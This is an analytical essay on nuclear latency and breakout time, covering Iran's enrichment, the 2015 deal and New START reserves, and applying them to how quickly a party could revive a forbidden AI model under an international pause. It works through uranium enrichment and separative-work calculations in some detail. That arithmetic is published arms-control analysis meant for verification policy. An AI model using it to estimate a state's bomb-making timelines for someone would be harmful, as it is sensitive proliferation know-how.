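### Does latency protect a country?

In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had no bomb, but it did have a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade. Fuhrmann begins *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of his book, with this threat and asks whether such threats work.

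Fuhrmann thinks that being able to build a bomb can help a country deter an attack. An attacker might hold back for fear of provoking its neighbour into becoming a nuclear power, or because the neighbour could finish a bomb during the war and use it. If the neighbour is very close to having a bomb, the attacker may not even be sure that it is still unarmed. But the punishment would come late, and carrying out the threat would also hurt the defender badly. Rivals may also decide to strike before the country has a bomb. Fuhrmann concludes that latency helps only when a country has a working plant, the stakes are high, and it can convince others that it is not moving towards a bomb. He said in his talk that to deter a fast invasion, a country would need to be within days of having one.

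Tristan Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) studied how countries use nuclear latency to extract concessions, especially from the United States, and found a "sweet spot" between too little capacity and too much. A country with hardly any technology can't make its threat believable, while nobody believes that a country that has nearly finished will stop if it gets what it asked for. His later book, according to New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*, tests this "threat-assurance trade-off" on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. Four cases can show how the bargaining works but not how often it succeeds, especially since all four countries tried it.

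The statistical studies disagree. When Fuhrmann and Tkach introduced their dataset in 2015, they reported that latent countries were less likely than others to be the target of a military dispute, a category that runs from threats to war. Two years later Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, used a different research design and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence." They found no significant link between latency and being the target of violent disputes, but they found that latent countries were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

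Fuhrmann's newer work suggests one way to reconcile these results. He measured how similarly pairs of rival countries voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. He then compared how their voting changed after one of them acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant with how it changed over the same years in similar pairs where neither did. When the country with the new plant showed restraint, the rivals' positions moved 8 to 12% closer, and the effect lasted at least six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they moved 10 to 32% further apart. Restrained countries also went through fewer international crises, and those allied with the United States eventually got more American troops. Countries without restraint faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

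An 8% change in voting similarity is a much smaller effect than preventing a war, and the result depends on how Fuhrmann coded restraint. He coded what each government was doing, but rivals respond to what they *believe* it is doing, and he acknowledged that even officials of the same country often disagree about that. He now regards the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

All of these studies also face a selection problem, because some of the conditions that lead countries to acquire latency also affect how often they get into conflicts. Whitlark and Mehta found that rivalries, alliances and economic strength push countries towards latency. A country surrounded by enemies is likely to get into more disputes whether or not it has a centrifuge, so latency can appear to cause disputes that it didn't cause. Rich countries with American protection are attacked less anyway, which makes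 latency look safer than it is. Researchers can adjust for the rivalries and alliances they can measure, but not for a government's private expectation of war.

Preventive strikes also distort the sample. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. By Fuhrmann and Tkach's count, Iraq did not become latent until 1983, and Syria never did. A study of how often latent countries are attacked would therefore miss the two best-known strikes on nuclear programmes, because neither country was latent at the time. The strikes on Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 came too late for these datasets, but they hit a country that was plainly latent and had no bomb.

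The evidence that nuclear latency deters attack is weak, while the evidence that it wins attention and reassurance from allies is somewhat better. The danger seems greatest when rivals think a country is about to finish a bomb. For an AI agreement, this suggests that whether rivals believe a government will hold back would matter at least as much as how much capacity it has. A government that kept a large stock of chips for ordinary business might worry its rivals less than one that kept a smaller stock idle and would not explain why.

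### Why the treaty permits it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits every other member not to build or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV affirms their right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Countries without bombs would have been unlikely to sign if they had to give up nuclear power while the five kept both their weapons and their power stations. The treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, but members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections, which check that nuclear material stays in civilian use.

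A member may also leave the treaty on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It can therefore build an enrichment plant legally, run it for years under inspection, and then withdraw. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, though it had broken the rules well before it left.

Inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant holds, but not what the government plans to do with it. Levite (2014) noted that many of the activities a weapons programme needs have another plausible explanation, civilian or military. Some of these explanations are good. For example, a country that relies on nuclear power has an obvious reason to want its own supply of enriched uranium. According to RSIS (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States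 will ban Russian enriched uranium from 2028.

Whitlark and Mehta found, however, that energy needs did not usually predict which countries became latent. Of the 32 latent countries on their list, ten acquired the bomb, seventeen more had a weapons programme at some point, and only five never had one. Even those five are not all clear cases. Spain is one of them, yet Fuhrmann cites a 1987 report in the newspaper *El País* that Spanish officials saw their nuclear capacity as a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa.

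Intelligence agencies have been wrong in both directions about states' nuclear plans. In July 1972 the US State Department thought India had no plans to develop nuclear weapons, but India set off a nuclear explosion less than two years later. In October 2002 American intelligence wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. A state's intentions can also change while its equipment stays the same. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, called latency a real but "slippery" concept, and much of the slipperiness comes from the difficulty of judging intentions that can change.

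It is even harder to infer a country's intentions from its AI chips. A country with two power reactors and a huge enrichment plant has to explain why it needs so much capacity, but a country could find paying customers for almost any number of advanced chips. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans the weapon but allows the civilian industry, so states have to live with neighbours that could later decide to build weapons.

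### New START and the warheads in storage

Countries that already have nuclear weapons hedge as well. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the long-range weapons ready for use on missiles and at bomber bases. It also capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700, but it did not limit warheads in storage.

Negotiators had a practical reason for leaving stored warheads uncounted. An inspector at a missile base could pick a missile and count the objects under its nose cone. The hosts covered these objects beforehand to hide their design. Counting stored warheads would have meant entering the bunkers where both countries keep their most secret weapons, and the two governments had never agreed on a way to do it. Bomber warheads were also hard to count, so the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it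 could carry.

The United States and Russia both kept large reserves of warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in early 2025 that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads, including some short-range bombs in Europe, and 1,930 more in storage. It put Russia's stored strategic warheads at about 1,100. The Pentagon has called its reserve a "hedge" since the 1990s. The reserve can replace a type of warhead that turns out to be faulty, and it lets the United States put more warheads on its existing missiles if relations with Russia collapse.

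Many American and Russian nuclear missiles have room for more warheads than they carry. The 400 American Minuteman missiles carry one warhead each but have space for three. The Trident missiles on submarines can carry eight and usually carry four or five. Either country could therefore have deployed far more than the 1,550 warheads New START allowed without building a new missile or warhead, and the treaty let them keep that ability for as long as it lasted.

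Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would still respect the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 he rejected an extension and called for a new and better treaty. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Either government can drop this political statement at any time. The expiry removed the last binding cap on the two largest nuclear arsenals and the legal barrier to loading the stored warheads.

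A non-deployment promise for AI models would resemble New START in leaving the reserve alone. But loading reserve warheads is slow. Crews can arm bombers within days or weeks, while a submarine has to return to port, and opening hundreds of missile silos could take years. Satellites can watch at least some of this work. Norvane, the company in the earlier example, needed only an afternoon to switch models, and its building would look the same from above whichever one was running.

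## How is nuclear breakout time calculated, and what did it do for the Iran deal?

A government should worry more about a neighbour's latency if the neighbour could use it quickly. For uranium, experts express that speed as breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. They calculate it from how much uranium the country holds, how enriched that uranium already is, and how much enrichment its centrifuges can do in a year.

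The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran chose its main limits to lengthen breakout time. By American estimates, it rose from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and by May 2025 the estimate was under a week. Inspectors have not been able to check Iran's enriched uranium since the bombing of June 2025, so outsiders no longer have the data to calculate breakout time.

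### What centrifuges do

Nearly all natural uranium is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier than the uranium-235 that a bomb needs. As uranium gas spins inside a centrifuge, the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge changes the mixture so little that engineers connect many in a cascade, passing the richer gas forward and the poorer gas back. The plant ends up with a small amount of enriched product and a much larger amount of waste.

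Plants enrich uranium by removing uranium-238. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough that it can't rule out a bomb. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kg of uranium. A plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste needs about 6,060 kg of natural uranium to make that much. It discards about 5,320 kg of this in reaching 3.67%, a typical level for reactor fuel, and another 700 kg in reaching 60%. Between 60% and 90%, it discards only 14 kg.

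### The calculation

Let F, P and W be the kilograms of feed, product and waste, and f, p and w the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Whatever goes in must come out, both for uranium as a whole and for uranium-235:

F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

Together these give the feed a plant needs for a given product:

F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

The next step is to work out how much enriching this involves. Physicists use a value function, which assigns a number to a kilogram of uranium according to its enrichment x:

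V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as either isotope becomes purer, because the plant has to separate both. The separative work, S, is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in:

S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

Engineers measure uranium enrichment work in separative work units (SWU) and rate centrifuges by how many SWU they can do in a year. A plant with a total capacity of C SWU per year needs T = S / C years to do S SWU of work.

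Suppose a country has plenty of uranium enriched to 3.67%. For one bomb it needs 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.0367 − 0.003), or 739 kg, of which 712 kg becomes waste. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 3.028 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass, then subtracting the feed from the sum of the other two, gives 49 + 4,107 − 2,239, or about 1,920 SWU.

The table below shows the same calculation for other starting points. The last column assumes a plant that can do 4,550 SWU a year, roughly what the 2015 deal let Iran operate.

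| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Share of work already done | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.71%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | none | 14 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 739 kg | 1,920 SWU | 64% | 5 months |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 97.6% | 10 days |

Doubling the number of centrifuges halves the breakout time. Starting from uranium enriched to 60% instead of natural uranium cuts it by a factor of more than 40. Without that stock, a country would need over 40 times as many centrifuges to get the same effect. Stored enriched uranium preserves work its owner has already done, much as a file of model weights does.

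A country can go even faster by wasting material. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculated that Iran could raise its whole stock of 60% uranium, 440.9 kg before the 2025 strikes, to 90% with only 564 SWU. That would be enough for nine bombs at about 63 SWU each, half the figure in the table. Goldston's figure is lower because it assumes the waste would still contain about 20% uranium-235. Each bomb would then use up 49 kg of the stock instead of 42 kg, which probably explains why Goldston got nine bombs while Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has spoken of as many as ten.

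### What the 2015 deal limited

Iran agreed the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015. Before the deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, about 10,000 of which were running, and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

For ten years, the deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges, all of them its oldest model, the IR-1. For fifteen years, Iran could not enrich above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg of uranium gas at that level. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, just over a quarter of what one bomb requires. To get under the limit, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia in December 2015. It also had to fill the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, which blocked its route to a plutonium bomb.

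With so little enriched uranium, Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, and a bomb's worth would have taken about 4,400 SWU instead of 1,920. If an IR-1 does about 0.9 SWU a year, a rough calculation shows how much each limit contributed:

| Time to one bomb's worth | 10,000 centrifuges | 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Ample stock at 3.67% | 2.6 months | 5.1 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 5.9 months | 11.6 months |

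The US government's more detailed models gave similar estimates of two or three months before the deal and one year after it. Either limit alone would have roughly doubled the breakout time. Having a common measure for both limits was convenient in a negotiation, because one side could offer to give up centrifuges in exchange for keeping more uranium, and both could see how the trade would change the breakout time.

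The limit on enrichment level mattered because a weight limit alone would have been nearly useless. At 60%, the same 203 kg of uranium would be enough for almost five bombs, and 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges could finish enriching the uranium for the first one in ten days.

The one-year breakout time was meant to be temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that the estimate would have started to fall as the deal's limits expired, beginning in January 2026.

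### Why a year seemed long enough

A long breakout time helps only if other governments notice the attempt and can stop it before it succeeds. The requirement is simple to write down:

breakout time > detection time + response time

Detection would have been quick at Iran's declared plants. Inspectors could visit Natanz, the main site, every day, and instruments there measured the enrichment level continuously. If inspectors suspected a site that Iran had not declared, Iran could dispute their access for up to 24 days before it had to let them in. A complaint could then take 35 days to go through the deal's dispute procedure and another 30 days at the UN Security Council before the old sanctions returned automatically. The whole process could take about three months.

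With a breakout time of two or three months, Iran could have had enough enriched uranium for a bomb by the time the sanctions returned. With a breakout time of a year, governments would still have had about nine months to let the sanctions work, negotiate or prepare a military strike. Nobody could calculate how long governments would need, so the choice of a year was partly a judgement about what Iran would accept.

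The procedural deadlines also depended on governments acting as soon as they had evidence. Iran started exceeding the limits in July 2019, and the IAEA confirmed it within days. Britain, France and Germany did not trigger the return of UN sanctions until August 2025, six years later. They had hoped to save the deal, which the United States had left before Iran exceeded the limits.

### What the number leaves out

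Besides enriching enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would have to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape it, and surround it with explosives that compress it evenly from all sides. In 2015 American intelligence thought this work would take about a year and that Iran could do it while enriching, according to the Congressional Research Service. A complete weapon was therefore also about a year away, so leaving this work out of the breakout calculation made little difference.

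Breakout time leaves out the work of building the weapon, and this omission made a large difference later. In March 2022 a State Department official said Iran could produce the uranium for a bomb in as little as a week, while another official said a month later that building the weapon would still take about a year. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, told Congress it would take "several months" but did not explain his estimate. The best argument for ignoring this stage is that outsiders can hardly see it. A small team can work on explosives in an ordinary-looking building, whereas enrichment at a declared plant happens in front of inspectors. That is a good reason to base limits on enrichment, but breakout time still doesn't predict when a country will have a bomb.

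The calculation also assumes that the country uses plants that inspectors know about. In a covert breakout, it would enrich uranium at an undeclared site, and other governments might not learn of the decision until it was too late to respond. The US government has judged that Iran was more likely to do this than to use its declared plants, although neither the US nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment. Iran had built Natanz and its mountain plant at Fordow in secret, and the world learned of Natanz only in 2002 and of Fordow in 2009.

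To guard against a secret plant, the negotiators had inspectors monitor the supplies it would need, including the production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25. The limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium also helped. Goldston estimated that one cascade of 175 IR-6 machines, a much newer Iranian model, can do 912 SWU a year. If Iran had hidden such a cascade and fed it all the enriched uranium that the deal allowed, plus natural uranium, it would have needed nearly five years to make enough material for a first bomb. Goldston calculated that it would need only 25 days if it started with uranium enriched to 60%.

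There was also a dispute over how well the machines work. IR-1s break down often, and outside estimates of their output ranged from about 0.7 to 1 SWU a year. Under the deal's limits, that range alone puts breakout time anywhere from ten and a half to fifteen months. Critics also worried about the roughly 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced model, that Iran had to put into storage. Reinstalling them might have doubled Iran's capacity and cut breakout time to about half a year, plus installation time. Inspectors had the stored machines under seal and would soon have noticed if Iran took them out. They could also settle some of the dispute over output by calculating it from their records of how much gas entered and left a cascade. Goldston got the figure of 912 from two sets of such records, which agreed.

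The choice of what to count adds more uncertainty. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, counts 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium as one bomb's worth in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024). That amount contains about a tenth less uranium-235 than 25 kg of the pure isotope. The time to a first bomb also reveals little about how quickly the next few could follow. In November 2024, the Institute estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for almost ten bombs in its first month. Two countries with the same breakout time could differ greatly in how many bombs they could soon make, and a country with one untested device is in a much weaker position than a country with ten.

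A range of estimates would have been more honest than "one year", but a State Department official defended the number to the Congressional Research Service in 2021 as "a useful metric to help quantify" what American negotiators wanted. Breakout time is much better for comparing two proposals than for predicting a date, because an error in the assumed output of a centrifuge affects both proposals in the same way.

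### How a year became a week

Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in steps. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021. In February it ended the extra monitoring that the deal required, so inspectors could no longer see how many centrifuges it was making. In April it began enriching to 60%.

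State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that a return to the deal would not have restored the full year of breakout time, even if Iran gave up the extra uranium and centrifuges, because Iran had learned to run better ones.

In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security had reached a similar estimate, assuming Iran used just four cascades of advanced centrifuges and part of its stock of 60% enriched uranium. It warned that the IAEA might not detect this promptly if Iran delayed inspectors' access. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors normally check such material once a month, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). They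 were visiting the main Iranian plants more often than that, but even a short delay could have given Iran enough time to produce the uranium before they returned.

By then Iran's breakout time was much too short for diplomacy. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The IAEA's rules required the Board to report this to the Security Council, but it delayed doing so until September 2026 to give Iran more time, as France, Germany, Britain and the United States acknowledged in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The vote to report Iran was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026). China and Russia, which can both veto new sanctions, voted against.

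Only military force could be a fast enough response. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined on 22 June. Yet American intelligence had assessed earlier that year that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and Grossi later said that the IAEA had no information in June 2025 of an organised programme to build one. When breakout time is very short, rivals know they would have no time to react to a decision to build a weapon, whether or not anyone has made it. This fits Fuhrmann's finding that latency is most dangerous when rivals doubt a country's restraint.

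### After the strikes

The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Before it, American intelligence estimated that Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards it raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war Iran has not set back Iran’s nuclear programme* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, but the estimate had not changed after more than two months of war.

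The strikes evidently delayed Iran by some time, but they also led to inspectors losing their view of the programme. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. In September, Grossi negotiated a plan for their return, but Iran cancelled it in November. Since the attacks of February 2026, inspectors have entered only one of Iran's declared nuclear sites, the Bushehr power station, which they visited in June and September.

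The most detailed public account of what inspectors know is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026). The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, and the rest is an estimate. The IAEA wrote that it "cannot provide any information" on the present size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium, and it could not confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching. News reports still often present 440.9 kg as Iran's current holding.

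Only indirect evidence remains. Grossi believes the uranium is still in the country, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March 2026 that it was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. Both American and Iranian officials have said that enrichment has not restarted. But before the February attacks, satellite images showed vehicles coming and going at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, though the images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA asked to go in and check, and Iran refused.

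In June 2026, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum to end the war, which created a brief chance to deal with Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, reported that the two governments had agreed to settle what would happen to the stock, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Dilution reverses the centrifuges' work by mixing the uranium with less enriched uranium. Starting from uranium enriched to 5%, Iran would need about twelve times as much enrichment work to make a bomb as it would starting from 60%. It could enrich the diluted uranium again only if it had the centrifuges and the time.

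No dilution took place. The memorandum left the details to a final agreement and only required Iran to keep its programme as it was in the meantime. The interim deal before 2015 was stricter because it made Iran start diluting half of its 20% uranium at once, according to Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU*. Trump appeared to want the diluted uranium shipped abroad, which Iran rejected. The ceasefire broke down within two weeks. Negotiators held two rounds of talks on carrying out the memorandum, but its 60 days ran out on 17 August and neither side announced an extension, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026).

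The IAEA told its member states in a confidential report on 13 November that it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnels as the uranium. Iran told the IAEA it would not discuss new inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks.

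Inspectors also lost track of centrifuge production in 2021, so they don't know how many working machines Iran has. If it has none, it can't quickly enrich its 60% uranium to weapons grade. If it still has one IR-6 cascade and can reach the uranium, Goldston's 25-day figure still applies.

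## How fast could a party return to a forbidden AI capability?

For uranium, breakout time is the time needed to make one known product. For AI, it can mean the time needed to reproduce a model that someone has already trained, or to reach a capability that nobody has reached yet. Engineers can estimate the first because they know roughly how much computation the original training took, but any estimate of the second is mostly judgement.

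A party that still has a forbidden model's weights can run it again within hours. If it has deleted the weights but kept its methods and plenty of chips, it needs weeks or months. Longer estimates, from two years to more than ten, are for reaching new capabilities, and the longest assume a party with few chips.

### Four starting points

Suppose Norvane, the company in the earlier example, wants to run a forbidden model that has a trillion weights and takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It has 50,000 H100-equivalents, meaning as much computing capacity as 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. How long Norvane needs depends on what else it kept.

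| What Norvane still has | Steps left | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Free some chips, load the file, check that the model works | Hours |
| A model halfway through training | Resume the run, finish it, test the result | 5 weeks |
| Method and chips, but no weights | Repeat the whole run, then test the result | 10 weeks |
| Chips alone | Work out a method, collect data, then train and test | 6 months to several years |

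If Norvane already has the finished weights, getting the model running again would probably take about an afternoon. The two-terabyte file fits in the memory of four ordinary AI servers with eight H100s each. Reading it from a slow archive drive at 200 megabytes per second takes just under three hours, and fast drives inside the servers cut that to a couple of minutes. The engineers also have to move customers' work elsewhere, find software compatible with the model and check that its answers make sense. Norvane's 50,000 chips could then hold about 1,500 copies of the model.

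A partly trained model saves time roughly in proportion to the training already done. Developers save checkpoints at regular intervals during a run, because with tens of thousands of chips something breaks almost every day. A checkpoint contains the model's weights so far and the other data the training program needs to resume. If Norvane stopped halfway and kept the last checkpoint, it has five weeks of training left.

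However, counting FLOP can misstate how much of the work is done. More training does not turn a small model into a large one, so the FLOP already spent on a small model may count for less than their share of the total. Conversely, a model that has finished the long first stage of training, predicting text, may lack only the later stages, which score it on whole tasks and can add a lot of ability with comparatively little computation. A *permitted* model is also a partly trained forbidden one if its owner could keep training it past the limit. Reactor fuel poses the same problem, since most of the work of making bomb material has already gone into it.

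If Norvane deleted every copy of the weights but kept its chips, data, code and training records, it would have to repeat the training run. This should go more smoothly than the first time because Norvane already knows which experiments worked, and large developers typically spend more computing power on experiments than on the final run. Norvane may also have saved millions of the old model's answers. Developers can cheaply recover part of a model's ability by training a new model on its answers (distillation), so a thorough deletion order would have to cover the saved answers too.

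No formula can estimate how long a party with only chips would take, but the gaps between competitors give some idea. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, they thought the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These developers all had their own skilled staff and working methods already. A government that owned a warehouse of chips but had never trained a large model would presumably take longer, unless it could hire people who had.

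### How long retraining takes

The ten weeks in the table come from a formula much simpler than the one for uranium:

training time = required FLOP / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. In large runs it is usually below half, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. The calculations below assume 40% utilisation of chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100.

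Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about five years on 16 chips. On 10,000 chips, it would take just under three days.

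A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is small by current standards. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies rarely publish the size of their newest runs, so the table below uses 10²⁷ FLOP as a round number for a frontier run in late 2026, though this is probably too low for the largest runs.

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
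| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 29 days |

The last row is within reach of a large country. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a chip-smuggling estimate from the research group Epoch AI, implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the Chinese government could use all of them for one training run, the run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks.

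The largest projects anyone has described would be faster still. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* found that a national project with 27 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, by the end of 2027. The formula above gives 320 days for the same run, so Epoch presumably assumed about three times as much useful arithmetic per chip. Chips work roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which could explain much of the difference. Even at the slower rate, a project of that size would do 10²⁷ FLOP in about 26 hours, which is only slightly longer than it takes to retrieve and load a stored model.

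The shortest times in the table are too optimistic. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps that must happen in order, and beyond some point extra chips can't make a step any faster. With few chips, memory can run short. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP might train a model of 90 billion weights on 1.8 trillion tokens. Standard methods need around 16 bytes per weight during training, or 1.4 terabytes for this model, and sixteen H100s have only 1.28 terabytes. Engineers could work around the shortage, but training would be somewhat slower.

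Training methods also improve, which reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, the numerator in the formula. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, put the historical rate at threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes R operations to reach today would take R/3ᵗ after t years. The five-year run on 16 chips would take 20 months if it started a year from now, and less than seven months if it started in two years. On 10,000 chips, the two-year wait would cut the run from three days to under eight hours.

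A party with few chips would therefore finish sooner by waiting. If it starts its run on 16 chips today, it finishes in five years. If it waits a year and a half for better methods, the run takes eleven months, and it finishes after about two and a half years. Similarly, 16 chips could match a 10²⁷ run in just under nine years, including nearly eight years of waiting. This extrapolates the trend a long way, and some past gains came from methods that only help on large clusters. Still, if research continues, the 5,000-year figure greatly overstates the time needed.

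Loading finished weights takes a few hours, regardless of how training methods change. As retraining gets faster, deleting the weights therefore delays a party's return by less. If training became three times faster every year, Norvane's ten-week run would take about 20 hours after four years.

### What shortens the time during an agreement

A freeze on training would not stop breakout time from shrinking. Companies would probably keep buying chips to serve customers, and the same chips could later train a forbidden model. If a party's stock of chips doubles every year and its training methods become three times as efficient, its retraining time falls to a sixth each year. After two years, Norvane's retraining time would have fallen from ten weeks to about two days, even though it had kept every promise not to train.

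To keep the return time constant despite better training methods alone, each party would have to give up two-thirds of its chips every year. An allowance of 16 chips would fall to five after one year and to one after about two and a half. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on training methods as well. Otherwise, they argue, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

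They also worry about sudden jumps. Ho's study credited the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with a 7.2-fold saving alone. Another saving of that size would cut the five-year run on 16 chips to eight months. With steady progress, the parties would at least see their limits weakening, but a company that found a new method could keep it secret.

AI models now help to find better methods. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with research. METR measured the models' capabilities, which also depend on how many chips Anthropic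 used, so the result doesn't translate directly into FLOP. But if the efficiency gains in the formula came twice as fast, the required arithmetic would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold.

A freeze would slow some of this research, because testing new methods takes chips. But developers would still have the models they already use for it, including any they never released. The concern with a dormant model is therefore both what its owner could do with it directly and how much it would speed up development of the next one.

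Outsiders would have trouble estimating how fast a party could return to a forbidden capability. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. AI-assisted research has no equivalent of the gas records that inspectors used to measure Iran's centrifuges, and the most similar records are trade secrets.

However many models a party deletes, it can still return to at least the capability of openly published ones, because anyone can download their weights, keep a copy and train them further. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both above the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed for new runs. Open models have also come fairly close to the best private ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that near-frontier performance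 was one reason American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use was hard to track.

If an agreement set its limit below the best open model, governments would have to enforce a ban that anyone with a saved copy could break in an afternoon. If the limit is above that model, every party's breakout time starts from it, even for parties that have never trained a model. Those parties may lack the training data and the engineers, but they already have a partly trained version of a forbidden model. Each stronger model that someone publishes permanently moves the starting point closer to the limit.

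### Limits set by breakout time

A proposal written shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 would apply the logic of the Iran deal to an AI pause. Negotiators would start with a length of time, rather than the usual level of capability, number of chips or size of training run. They would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. The proposal defines these as fully autonomous recursive self-improvement or the ability to carry out biological attacks on people.

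The argument for setting a limit by working backwards from a dangerous capability is that a harmless model can still leave a rival too close to that capability. Better models speed up research, so the last fifth of the way there should take less time than the fifth before it. If a limit allows models that are 80% of the way there, a party that cheats might reach the capability before anyone noticed.

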